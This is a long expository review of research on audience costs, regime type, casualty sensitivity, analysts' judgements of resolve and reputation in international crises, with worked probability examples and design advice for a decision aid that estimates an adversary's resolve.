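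These histories are stronger evidence against lock-in than against the idea that threats carry information. Snyder and Borghard report that the leaders who did issue unambiguous ultimatums were almost always resolved to fight, and sometimes wanted a pretext for attacking. So an explicit ultimatum may be a good sign of resolve even if voters have nothing to do with it.

### Why the record hides large audience costs

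A defender of the theory can reply that leaders avoid situations in which backing down would hurt them most. Suppose that backing down would lower approval by 20 points for one group of leaders and by 2 points for another, and that each group makes 100 threats. The first group chooses its threats so carefully that it retreats only once, while the second retreats 30 times. The average drop in the historical record is then (1 × 20 + 30 × 2)/31, or about 2.6 points, even though backing down would lower approval by an average of 11 points across the two groups. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) mentions that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason.

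Historians can partly overcome this problem by reading cabinet papers, which may show a leader worrying about a punishment that never came. Snyder and Borghard found little of this worry, which is stronger evidence against the theory than the shortage of punished leaders. It is still not conclusive, because politicians may prefer not to put such motives in writing.

The same kind of selection affects tests of whether threats work. In *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), Fearon argues that most potential challengers stay away when a defender's interests are obviously strong. Those who start a crisis anyway are unusually determined, so contrary to common sense, the defender's threats may fail more often in these crises than in ones where its interests are weaker.

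Observers also can't tell whether a successful threat was a bluff, because the government never had to carry it out. Suppose governments make 100 threats. The targets give in to 60 and resist 40, and the governments carry out 30 of those 40. The other 10 were empty, but any number of the 60 successful threats might have been empty too, so the true share of empty threats lies anywhere from 10 to 70 percent.

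Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser's *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) re-examined the data behind the claim that democracies make more effective threats. It found few successful democratic threats in the data, and few threats of any kind, because the usual datasets record military disputes in general. Those datasets also did not properly measure whether a threat had worked. When Downes and Sechser used a dataset of coercive threats from 1918 to 2001, they found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than other countries'.

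### Estimating a cost that leaders avoid

Two studies have tried to measure audience costs without having to observe leaders incurring them. Each uses a structural model, in which the researchers specify a game that they assume governments are playing, then find the payoffs that make the recorded choices most likely. They can then infer a large audience cost from leaders' decisions not to back down.

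*Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (Kurizaki and Whang 2015) fitted a crisis game to disputes from 1919 to 1939. In the game, which is played once, governments move in turn and only the side that starts the crisis, the challenger, can face audience costs. The paper found that democratic leaders faced larger audience costs than other leaders, sometimes large enough to make war preferable to a concession, and that targets were more likely to give in to challengers with larger costs. However, the model assumes that audience costs vary linearly with a country's democracy score, so two countries with the same score receive the same estimate even if their politics differ in other ways.

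Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco dropped this assumption and estimated a separate audience cost for each of 125 countries. In their game, two countries are at peace, in crisis or at war each month. Each country chooses one of these three levels of hostility without seeing the other's choice, and the more hostile choice determines the next month's state. One country can therefore start a war alone, but both must stop fighting to end it. A country incurs its audience cost if it lowers its hostility during a dispute while its opponent maintains or raises the current level, but not if both step down together.

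Both countries look ahead, so a government may accept an audience cost today if it expects a lasting peace afterwards. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco assumed that each month counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A payoff a year away therefore counts only 28 percent as much as one today, which is rather impatient for a government.

They fitted the game to 179 pairs of countries over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007. The pairs were at peace about 95 percent of the time, and 72 percent of crisis months were followed immediately by peace. The method estimates a country's audience cost from how often it starts disputes and how often it backs down in them, after allowing for influences such as trade and relative military strength. It cannot produce an estimate for a country that had no disputes.

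Every country's estimate was negative, meaning that leaders lose something by backing down first. The averages for groups of countries were:

| Group | Average audience cost |
|---|---|
| Democracies and mixed regimes with a directly elected executive and no rival state | −17 |
| Democracies and mixed regimes with a rival state | −14 |
| Autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader | −12 |
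| Autocracies without such provisions | −8 |

The units express the cost relative to the random part of a government's payoffs, not as points of approval. If a government with a cost of −12 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its opponent will stand firm, its expected loss from stepping down is 2.4 units. That loss would cut the odds of stepping down, relative to another choice, to about one eleventh of what they would otherwise be.

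Individual countries often depart from the pattern. Bangladesh's estimate was only −1.9 despite a fairly high democracy score, and North and South Korea had similar costs. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco give a 95 percent confidence interval for each country, and their estimates tend to be less precise for countries such as Ghana, which had a single crisis with a single opponent. Estimates based on Kurizaki and Whang's formula correlate with theirs at only 0.18. Both methods give democracies higher costs on average, but they rank countries very differently.

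Small errors in estimating audience costs could matter a great deal. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco calculate that making Lebanon's audience cost one unit larger would reduce the long-run chance of peace with Israel by about 10 percentage points, mainly by making disputes last longer. For the two Koreas, making both sides' audience costs about two units larger would raise the chance of peace by 8 points.

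Across the whole sample, larger costs of backing down made a country more likely to stand firm in 78 percent of cases, with each pair of countries counted twice, once from each side. They made the country more likely to start disputes in 81 percent of cases, since a government that can commit itself to standing firm has more reason to start one. But its opponents became less likely to start disputes in 84 percent of cases, and peace became more likely overall in 65 percent.

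This is good evidence that leaders act as if backing down first would hurt them. It is weaker evidence about threats, because Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco define an audience cost as any loss from backing down before the opponent does, whether or not the leader threatened anything. They also assume this cost stays constant during a dispute, whereas it grows in Fearon's model. They rely on military incident data, so Downes and Sechser's complaint that such data contain few real threats applies here too.

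### Polarised publics

Political polarisation might weaken audience costs, because partisans may judge a president the same way whether or not he backs down. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, tested this during the 2016 American presidential transition. Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for an empty threat, and the results were similar when the leader was Barack Obama or an unnamed president. But Trump and Obama could each reduce the damage by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. The experiment took place before Trump had governed, so it is weak evidence about voters who have since watched him make and drop threats in office.

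More recent work examines how polarisation looks from abroad. The political scientist Rachel Myrick argues that policy swings between administrations make the United States a less reliable ally and a less credible adversary, according to Democracy Works' *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026). PRC Prague's *New cross-national survey data* reports that Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin's surveys in several countries found that public polarisation reduces foreign trust in the United States whichever party is in power.

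Both findings are compatible with that of Evers and colleagues, because voters may punish a bluff as much as ever even if foreigners no longer expect them to. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) make a similar distinction in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, where they note that most experiments study the public of the country making the threat, not the target's. A tool for estimating an adversary's resolve mainly needs information on how that adversary's leader expects voters at home to react to a bluff. Whether foreigners believe the threat matters more for predicting whether it will succeed.

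### How much weight to give a threat

A decision aid should start with the wording of the threat. When an explicit ultimatum names an action, a deadline and a military response, historical work supports a low bluff rate, and raising the estimated probability that the adversary is resolved from 40 percent to about 84 percent is defensible. For a warning of grave consequences, 52 percent is more realistic. Nobody has directly measured the bluff rate for either kind of threat, so the aid should try several values and show users how much the estimate changes.

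Ultimatums are rare even among resolved governments, but their rarity does not make them less informative. If 8 percent of resolved leaders and 1 percent of irresolute ones would issue an ultimatum, seeing one raises the estimated probability of resolve from 40 to 84 percent. The absence of one lowers it only to 38 percent.

Software that reads news and speeches could easily count the same threat many times. In the 52 percent example, resolved leaders are 1.6 times as likely as irresolute ones to make the threat. If ten ministers repeat it and the tool treats each statement as independent evidence, its estimate that the leader is resolved will rise to 99 percent. The ministers are probably following the same instructions, so the estimate should stay close to 52 percent.

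A tool should also record when a threat has made backing down more damaging for the opponent, because this changes the opponent's critical risk as well as the analyst's beliefs about it. The size of the change is uncertain, and the country estimates from 1993 to 2007 are too imprecise and too old to determine it. Evidence about the current leader would be more useful, such as whether the threat left a loophole, whether the public wanted a hard line before the threat, and whether domestic rivals are already using the promise against the government.

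A threat to fight reveals less about pain tolerance. The holder's prime minister may be ready to open fire if the claimant's sailors board a ship, but still withdraw after six months of lost exports. The promise on television has probably made withdrawal harder, but the research on audience costs provides no way to estimate how many more months of hardship the holder would endure as a result.

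## Does the type of government predict resolve?

Public threats reveal little about how much hardship an opponent will bear, so analysts often judge by its political system instead. Some think that democracies cannot tolerate casualties. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, reportedly said that a democracy cannot fight a Seven Years' War. Others think that democracies are slow to start wars but fight harder than dictatorships once at war.

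### What casualties do to public support

In a 1973 book, the political scientist John Mueller compared American polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars. In both wars, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties rose tenfold. Support therefore fell as much when casualties rose from 1,000 to 10,000 as when they rose from 10,000 to 100,000, and it fell 4 or 5 points with each doubling. If this pattern is general, the first casualties an enemy inflicts reduce support the most. After 50,000 casualties, the next 50,000 would reduce it by only 4 or 5 points.

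Total casualties can only go up, though, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of time. Anything that reduced support month by month could have produced a similar curve.

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler studied American opinion during the Iraq War and concluded that expectations of success mattered most. They also found that people tolerated more deaths if they thought the war was right, and that the effect of each belief depended on the other. They argue that the public can accept mounting casualties if it still expects to win, a thesis Reifler and Gelpi debated with a critic in *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*. On this view, casualties reduce support partly because people take them as a sign of failure. But support could also shape expectations, since people who already support a war may talk themselves into believing it is going well.

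Both studies cover one democracy fighting far from home. They cannot show that its public is more sensitive to casualties than a dictatorship's, or that it would react the same way if its own country were invaded.

### Do democracies give up on long wars?

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's 2002 book compared how different types of government fared in wars since 1816. Democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started, while dictatorships won 60 percent. When attacked, democracies won 63 percent of their wars and dictatorships won 34 percent.

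These figures fit the idea that democracies fight harder, but the 93 percent could also come from choosing easier wars. *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (Downes, 2009) sets out the argument that democratic leaders are more careful about which wars they start because they are more likely to lose office after a defeat. This explains less well the wars in which democracies were attacked, because they did not choose those. Downes re-examined the data with draws included and found no significant democratic advantage. Reiter and Stam disputed this in an exchange with Downes, *Correspondence* (Reiter, Stam and Downes, 2009).

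Reiter and Stam also looked at how armies performed in battle. According to Nakao's *Democratic Victory and War Duration* (2022), they found that democratic armies had better leadership, initiative and logistics, but not better morale, the item on their list closest to resolve. All three advantages shrank as wars went on.

Scott Bennett and Allan Stam's 1998 study of interstate wars from 1816 to 1990 gives Marshall's belief more support. Democracies were more likely to win early on, but after about 18 months they became far more likely than autocracies to quit, and more willing to settle for a draw or a defeat.

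Democracies won 20 of the 26 wars that ended within 18 months and 3 of the 7 that lasted longer. The sample of long wars is small, and if duration made no difference, democracies would still do at least this badly in them about one time in ten.

Even if the pattern is real, democracies may be quitting because they come to doubt that they can win, rather than because they can't bear the losses. In Nakao's model, a democracy picks a war it expects to win but isn't certain that it is the stronger side. Suppose it starts out 80 percent sure that it is, and the chance of a month passing without a decisive battle is 80 percent if the democracy is stronger and 90 percent if the autocracy is. After 12 such months, the democracy should be only 49 percent sure that it is stronger, and after 18 months, 32 percent. It could then give up with the same pain tolerance it had on the first day.

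Nakao then adds to the model citizens who can punish their leader for surrendering. They are optimistic at first and would be angry about a surrender, but they mind less as their hopes fade. Audience costs, which grow during a crisis in Fearon's model, may therefore shrink during a long war. A democracy could keep fighting after it stopped making sense to, and then quit fairly suddenly. Alexis de Tocqueville and Fred Iklé also thought that democracies find wars hard to end, because anyone who proposes peace on bad terms risks being called a traitor.

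Ukraine shows the risk of applying the 18-month figure to a particular country. The University of Virginia's *Why democracies win more wars than autocracies* presents Ukraine as a democracy well equipped to fight an autocracy, yet Ukraine was still fighting at the start of 2026, almost four years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Its own territory was at stake, which is probably a better guide to its resolve than its type of government.

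### Who can punish an autocrat?

All of these comparisons group very different autocracies together. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats face an audience of powerful insiders, even if ordinary citizens cannot punish the leader. Insiders can make a leader's threats believable if they are able and willing to remove the leader, if they disapprove of backing down, and if foreigners can see that removal is possible.

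Whether insiders can punish a leader depends largely on who controls the secret police and who hands out jobs. The KGB, which Nikita Khrushchev did not control, cooperated with the plotters who removed him as Soviet leader in 1964. Nearly all top officials kept their positions afterwards, so they had little to fear from his fall. Members of Argentina's junta removed three leaders between 1976 and 1983. Kim Il Sung, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of North Korea's Politburo and put relatives in high office. Officials who owe their jobs to a leader who can have them arrested for complaining are unlikely to punish him for a failed bluff.

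Weeks tested this on military disputes from 1946 to 1999 by looking at how often the target of a threat or use of force responded with military action of its own. Fewer responses would suggest that targets took the challenger more seriously. These are her estimates after allowing for differences such as military power, distance and the issue in dispute:

| Government making the challenge | Who might punish the leader | Chance that the target resists |
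|---|---|---|
| Established democracy | Voters and political rivals | 27% |
| Single-party regime | Senior party officials | 27% |
| Military regime | Senior officers | 37% |
| New democracy | Not yet clear to foreigners | 44% |
| Personalist regime | Nobody reliably | 48% |

Ruling families can play the same role in monarchies. Where the king's relatives hold the important posts, as in some Gulf states, Weeks's estimate is again about 27 percent. A king who rules alone is more like a personalist dictator.

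Democracies may look better in such comparisons partly because of the kinds of disputes they have. Gibler and Hutchison point out in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace* that democracies rarely have territorial disputes, in which targets are much more likely to resist. When democracies did make challenges over territory, they fared no better than other governments and often worse.

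Weeks's results concern whether foreigners believe a leader, not how much the leader will bear. If nobody can punish a dictator for backing down, there may also be nobody who can stop him from fighting on. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, a standard example of personalist rule, fought Iran for eight years. A tool that inferred low resolve from low audience costs would have badly underestimated Iraq's resolve in that war.

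### Could China's leaders back down?

China is a single-party state, so Weeks's argument implies that party officials are the main audience. Jessica Chen Weiss, who studies Chinese nationalism, argues that street protesters matter too. A protest against a foreign country can turn against the government, and it becomes harder to stop as it grows. A government that allows such a protest therefore takes a risk it would probably avoid if it planned to give way. China allowed protests in 1999 after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade. It prevented them in 2001 after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and it released the American crew after 11 days.

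If Weiss is right, what a government permits is better evidence of its resolve than how angry the public is. A government risks much less by allowing angry posts, which censors could easily delete, than by allowing a crowd outside an embassy. Vietnamese respondents in Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* tended to see online nationalism as a bluff and street protests as more credible.

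Foreign experts disagree about what Chinese public opinion shows about China's resolve. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 of them about a hypothetical crisis. When the crisis took place in private, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. When Chubb added Chinese public opinion to the scenario, American, British and Australian experts were more likely to raise their estimates of China's resolve than experts in six Indo-Pacific countries. Two decision aids that copied the judgement of experts from different countries could therefore produce different estimates of resolve from the same protest.

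Chinese citizens do seem to dislike empty threats. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, who disapproved when their government failed to carry out threats and commitments. But leaders may be able to avoid much of this disapproval. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, described a conflict between China and Japan to Chinese respondents and varied how the leader made concessions. In the experiment, which took place in 2015, Quek and Johnston found that approval rose above the level for a plain concession if the leader:

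- threatened economic sanctions instead of force
- appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country
- mentioned the cost of conflict to China's development
- accepted mediation by the United Nations.

Approval fell below that level when the leader gave in to American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. Leaders who would lose more by conceding have a higher critical risk, so an American threat could strengthen the resolve it was supposed to overcome. The same concession might be easier to make through UN mediation.

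More recent polling also suggests that the terms of a concession matter. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors*, surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026 about Scarborough Shoal, which China and the Philippines both claim. They found that 43 percent would support China backing down on its claim if the Philippines ended its defence treaty with the United States, while 37 percent would not. If the Philippines instead offered support for China's position on Taiwan, 38 percent would support backing down and 45 percent would oppose it.

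This public seems willing to let its leaders make some deals. But people in an authoritarian state may not tell a survey company what they think, and they cannot vote their leaders out. The opinions of a few senior party officials could matter far more, and nobody has run a survey experiment on those officials.

### How much countries of the same type differ

Weeks's categories match the country estimates in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* fairly well on average. Personalist leaders had smaller audience costs than democratic ones. Regimes run by civilian party elites had slightly larger costs than democracies, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

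The categories are much less useful for judging a single country. The correlation between a country's democracy score and its estimated audience cost has a magnitude of only 0.18, so the score accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in how countries rank. The number of rival states a country has accounts for about 10 percent, and countries with more rivals tend to have smaller estimated costs. Voters may give leaders more freedom when the country faces a dangerous neighbour.

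Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Supplementary Appendix* estimates India's audience cost at −3.8, while the average for democracies and mixed regimes with a rival is −14. Pakistan's estimate is almost the same as India's, at −3.6, although a general ruled Pakistan for about half of the study period. Saudi Arabia's is −4.8, so its king appears to lose slightly more by backing down than an Indian prime minister does. The standard errors for India and Pakistan are about 0.9, which is too large to tell the two countries apart but small enough to show that India is far from its group's average.

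For countries with few disputes, the estimates are close to useless. Benin's is −2.5, with a 95 percent interval from about −20 to +15. That interval includes the average for every type of government in the study.

### What a tool should use instead of a label

A tool should not treat "democracy" or "autocracy" as evidence of pain tolerance. The research on casualties does not compare the two, and the research on long wars has too few cases and too many competing explanations. A finer label, such as "personalist", is a reasonable starting point for judging whether a leader's threats are credible, but it adds little. Suppose half of all challenges came from single-party regimes and half from personalist ones. Weeks's estimates imply that knowing the regime type would then improve a forecaster's Brier score for predicting resistance by only about 5 percent.

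Regime labels can also mislead users. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people in the United States, Britain, Israel and South Korea thought autocracies were much more likely than democracies to follow through on threats to use force. But Weeks found that real targets resisted personalist regimes more often than they resisted democracies. A user who sees the label "autocracy" may adjust for it when the tool has already done so.

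A tool would do better to record the facts behind a regime's label than to rely on the label itself. Researchers classify a regime as personalist partly by asking whether the leader personally controls the security services and whether officials need the leader's favour to get high office. A tool can record the answers, with dates, along with who belongs to the coalition that keeps the leader in power and what would happen to them if the leader fell. It should also record the rules of succession and whether anyone has ever used them to remove a leader. These facts can change while the label stays the same. China remained a single-party state when it abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, but the estimates of its audience costs use data that stop in 2007, so they don't reflect that change.

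When a new leader takes over, as in Iran in 2026, the tool should widen its range of estimates even if the constitution has not changed. The new leader may depend on different people, and foreigners will have had little chance to see whether those people can punish the leader for backing down.

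## How do leaders and analysts judge resolve?

People guess how firmly a government will stand from its political system, its army, its interests, its threats and its conduct in earlier crises. Leaders who have met their opponent often trust their own impression. Researchers know a fair amount about which cues people use, but much less about which cues lead to accurate estimates.

### What ordinary observers look for

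Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe each option by a list of traits and vary all the traits at random. American citizens read about a crisis between two unnamed countries and judged the countries' resolve. The traits included each country's capabilities, stakes, type of government and behaviour in past crises, and whether it had sent a costly signal by tying its hands or sinking costs.

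Assigning traits to countries at random separates cues that usually go together. Strong countries may also have long records of standing firm, so someone who expects a strong country to hold out could be judging by its strength or its record. When military strength is assigned at random, strong and weak countries have similar records on average. If respondents then chose the strong country 60 percent of the time and the weak one 40 percent, the 20-point difference would be the effect of strength alone.

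Capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions all had large effects on how respondents judged resolve. Kertzer and colleagues call their respondents "intuitive deterrence theorists" because deterrence theory emphasises these same cues. Respondents also judged democracies less resolved than autocracies. A group of elite decision makers shared the public's view of democracies and interpreted costly signals in much the same way.

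*Democratic Reputations in Crises and War* (Renshon, Yarhi-Milo and Kertzer, 2023) reports experiments on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and on six national samples in four democracies. Participants thought much better of democracies in war than in crises. An opponent might therefore doubt a democracy's threat but still expect it to fight well if war came.

Most people in Asia have feelings about China that they wouldn't have about a hypothetical "Country A". In 2022, Chubb and colleagues surveyed 13,051 people in 11 countries in China's region. Respondents read that vessels or border patrols from their own country and China had accidentally collided, killing people on both sides. In the scenario, China was demanding to arrest their country's commander and privately threatening economic punishment or force. Respondents then estimated the chances that China would use force,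 punish their country economically or eventually back down.

In one survey, people who thought China was militarily strong put the chance that it would use force at 65.5 percent on average, compared with 59.8 percent for everyone else. Feelings towards China mattered about as much. People with cold feelings put the chance of force at 68.1 percent and the chance that China would back down at 41.1 percent, while people with warm feelings put them at 61.3 and 55.1 percent. The survey results don't establish whether disliking China makes people see it as resolved or seeing it as resolved makes them dislike it. Either way, a tool that collects expert opinions may partly be measuring how much the experts like the country.

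Past conduct had less influence than in the American experiment. People in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, which have all lost territory or soldiers to Chinese action, were no more likely than people elsewhere to expect force. But comparing three countries with eight others could easily miss a real effect.

The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Across the region, respondents gave an average chance of 64.2 percent that China would use force and 47.4 percent that it would back down, which add up to about 112 percent. China could try force and then back down, but few respondents probably had that in mind. A tool that surveys experts should use mutually exclusive outcomes and check that the answers add up to 100 percent.

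### Leaders' impressions and intelligence counts

Leaders have information that survey respondents lack, including impressions from meeting the opponent in person. *Knowing the Adversary* (Yarhi-Milo, 2014) examines how British governments judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union, using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. The book is about judgements of long-term intentions, such as whether a country meant to expand, rather than resolve in a particular crisis, but the habits Yarhi-Milo found could plausibly affect both.

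Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, which is personal, concrete and emotionally involving. According to Yarhi-Milo, they treated an opponent's tone of voice, mannerisms and mood as important intelligence. Neville Chamberlain and other British decision makers repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances, which Hitler could give without sacrificing anything. Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped transform his view of the Soviet Union. American intelligence reports at the time described Gorbachev's accommodating posture as a ploy to gain time, but Reagan essentially ignored them, Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti (2016) in the interview *Q&A*.

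Intelligence organisations preferred to count weapons. Armies are hard to hide and easy to track from year to year, so the organisations became expert in them and used that expertise to judge intentions. In April 1938, Britain's Chiefs of Staff estimated from the pace of German rearmament that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939.

American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those projections. A decision aid that reads such reports could treat the projected forces as independent evidence of hostility, although the analysts had assumed that hostility when making the projections.

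Yarhi-Milo did not test whether leaders or intelligence services were more accurate, and her cases are mixed. Reagan's impression of Gorbachev looks better in hindsight than the intelligence reports, while Chamberlain's trust in Hitler was a disaster. Even so, analysts may defer to a leader's impression. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of intelligence, recalled that when he briefed the president, he kept in mind that Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and he himself had not.

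### Fitting evidence to what one already believes

Officials on the same side often read the same act differently. Robert Vansittart, a British official who distrusted Germany from the start, took many of its actions between 1934 and 1939 as signs of hostile intent, while Nevile Henderson, who held a milder view, discounted many of them. US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger never accepted Gorbachev's costly concessions as reassuring. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still saw the Soviet Union as merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan.

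A central argument of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is that people fit new information to their existing beliefs, often without noticing. They need some beliefs to make sense of ambiguous events, but it is hard to know when they are fitting the evidence too closely to those beliefs.

Suppose the holder in the reef dispute withdraws two of its ships, and a resolved government is half as likely to do this as an irresolute one. A hawkish analyst who was 80 percent sure that the holder was resolved should drop to 67 percent, and a dovish analyst who started at 30 percent should drop to 18 percent. They still disagree by 49 points, though neither has made a mistake. But if the hawk decides that the withdrawal must be a trick and stays at 80 percent, he is using his prior belief to interpret the evidence. He might be right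 about the trick, but if he can explain away any withdrawal, he can't learn about the holder's resolve from one.

A tool can make shifting interpretations easier to detect by having analysts estimate in advance how likely a resolved opponent and an irresolute one would be to take each step. If an analyst said on Monday that withdrawing ships would be a sign of weakness but on Friday calls the withdrawal a trick, the tool can prompt the analyst to explain the change.

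Experiments give mixed evidence on how much an observer's outlook matters. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that both tying hands and sinking costs made a country look more resolved to members of the Knesset. How credible the members found these signals depended on their foreign policy outlook, especially their faith in military force, and not on their military or political experience. In the American conjoint experiment, however, people with different foreign policy views responded to the cues in much the same way. Hawkish respondents in the 11-country survey were no more likely to expect China to use force once Chubb and colleagues allowed for other differences, and they were slightly more likely to expect it to back down. Correcting every hawk's estimate downwards would therefore be a mistake.

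### Seeing a single mind, and seeing one's own

Jervis also argued that governments see their opponents as more unified and deliberate than they are. An observer sees what a foreign government does but seldom sees the quarrels, accidents and disobedience behind it, so unrelated acts look like parts of a plan.

Assuming that a government ordered everything its forces did can badly distort an estimate of its resolve. Suppose an adversary's coastguard ship rams a fishing boat. Before the ramming, an analyst was 40 percent sure that the adversary's cabinet was resolved. The analyst thinks a resolved cabinet would order a ramming 20 percent of the time and an irresolute one 5 percent. If every ramming came from the cabinet, the estimate should rise to 73 percent. But if there is also a 15 percent chance, whatever the cabinet wants, that a captain rams a boat without orders, the estimate should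 rise to only 54 percent. The analyst needs to know whether the cabinet ordered the ramming before deciding how much to raise the estimate.

The other mistake is to assume that the opponent sees the situation the way one's own government does. Leaders who know that their aims are defensive tend to think the opponent knows it too. If the opponent then buys more weapons, they see it as aggression because they can't imagine that the opponent fears them. In Jervis's "deterrence model", an opponent that arms is probing for weakness, and firmness will stop it. In his "spiral model", each side arms out of fear, and firmness makes the other more afraid.

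Leaders can misjudge an adversary's pain tolerance by assuming that it weighs losses as they do. A cabinet that would give up a reef after three months of lost exports may expect the government that holds it to do the same, although that government's ministers might fear disgrace much more than recession.

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) asked members of the public in China and the United States to consider a crisis from the opponent's point of view. This often led people to favour escalation instead of cooperation, perhaps because they imagined the opponent's thoughts as hostile. A tool that writes a speech in the opponent's voice could have the same effect on its users, so it should offer more than one account of what the opponent may be thinking and cite evidence for each.

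### Judging resolve in a committee

To test whether advisers might correct a leader's mistakes, *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) compared groups with individuals in a large experiment. Both first assessed an adversary's resolve and then received new information, including costly signals. The groups started with significantly higher estimates and revised them less.

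These two tendencies can reinforce each other. Suppose an individual sees a 50 percent chance that an adversary is resolved, a group sees a 60 percent chance, and both then observe a conciliatory signal that a resolved adversary is half as likely to send as an unresolved one. The individual should drop to 33 percent and the group to 43. If the group moves only half as far as it should, it ends at 51 percent, and the gap between them grows from 10 points to 18. A signal of firmness would narrow the gap, because the individual would rise fully from a lower starting point while the group would rise too little from a higher one.

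Groups' higher starting point might be right for some adversaries, so the result does not prove that groups are less accurate. But if the first impression matters more than any later signal, whoever speaks first in a crisis meeting has a lot of influence. A decision aid could collect each member's estimate before the discussion and show the whole range. It should be careful about presenting its own estimate first, since the committee may stick to that number too.

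Who takes part in the deliberations also matters. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Confrontational policies became more likely as hawks came to dominate the debate, even after the researchers controlled for the president's own views. The study measured decisions, not estimates of resolve, so it can't show whether the hawks changed what presidents believed about the adversary or only what they wanted to do about it.

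### Does past conduct create a reputation?

Governments have fought partly to convince future opponents of their resolve. A 1965 US Defense Department memo attributed 70 percent of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. Political scientists disagree about whether opponents pay attention to such efforts.

Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996 that people explain an adversary's behaviour differently depending on whether they like the result. If the adversary backs down, they think circumstances forced it to, and don't expect it to do so again. If it stands firm, they blame its character. On this theory, an adversary can gain a reputation for resolve but will rarely get one for weakness.

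In *What causes credibility?* (2001), Daryl Press used government archives to study American and British decision making in the crises over Berlin and Cuba from 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet its credibility in Washington and London grew. Officials there worried constantly about their own reputations but did not use the Soviet record to judge Soviet threats. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), Press found a similar pattern in Germany before the Second World War. German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany.

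In 2015, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo analyzed data on 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and assumed that the damage faded steadily over ten years. In *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016), they report that countries that had capitulated were twice as likely to face another challenge, while countries that had fought and won faced fewer challenges.

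The result held when they accounted for how many disputes a country had recently been in, and when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. The size of the effect depended on who the potential challenger was and what the dispute was about. A recent capitulation raised the chance of a challenge from countries other than the original opponent by about 60 percent instead of 100. A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year. Yielding over something else had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which could have been due to chance.

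### How both sides could be right

Press studied what leaders said during crises, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied whether crises began. Past conduct may matter most before a crisis, when a possible challenger has little other evidence of resolve. Once the crisis starts, leaders talk about troop movements and negotiations, but they may already have used the opponent's record to judge how much it cares about the issue.

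The selection effect that Fearon described for threats can also hide the effects of reputation. Two countries might each have 100 potential challengers, 20 determined and 80 half-hearted. One country has a record of standing firm, so only the 20 determined challengers challenge it, and half of them back down. The other recently gave in, so all 20 determined challengers and 40 half-hearted ones challenge it. Six of the determined and 24 of the half-hearted challengers back down, or 30 of the 60. A researcher who looked only at crises would see each country succeed half the time and conclude that reputation made no difference. But the country that gave in faced three times as many challenges, and only 30 percent of determined challengers backed down against it, compared with 50 percent against the other country.

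This explanation is hard to test, because if leaders' views of an opponent's interests already reflect its past conduct, the archives could look the same whether or not reputation matters. Press's Soviet case is harder to explain this way, because Soviet credibility rose despite years of empty threats that should have lowered it. Growing Soviet power may have outweighed those threats, but that would mean reputation was the weaker influence in some of the most dangerous crises of the Cold War.

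The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain raises another objection in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016). Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured who won earlier disputes rather than what anyone believed about the winners, and other countries may avoid challenging a country simply because it is good at winning. Their statistics account for differences in national capabilities, but the standard index of population, industry and military resources could easily miss a badly led army or an unpopular government.

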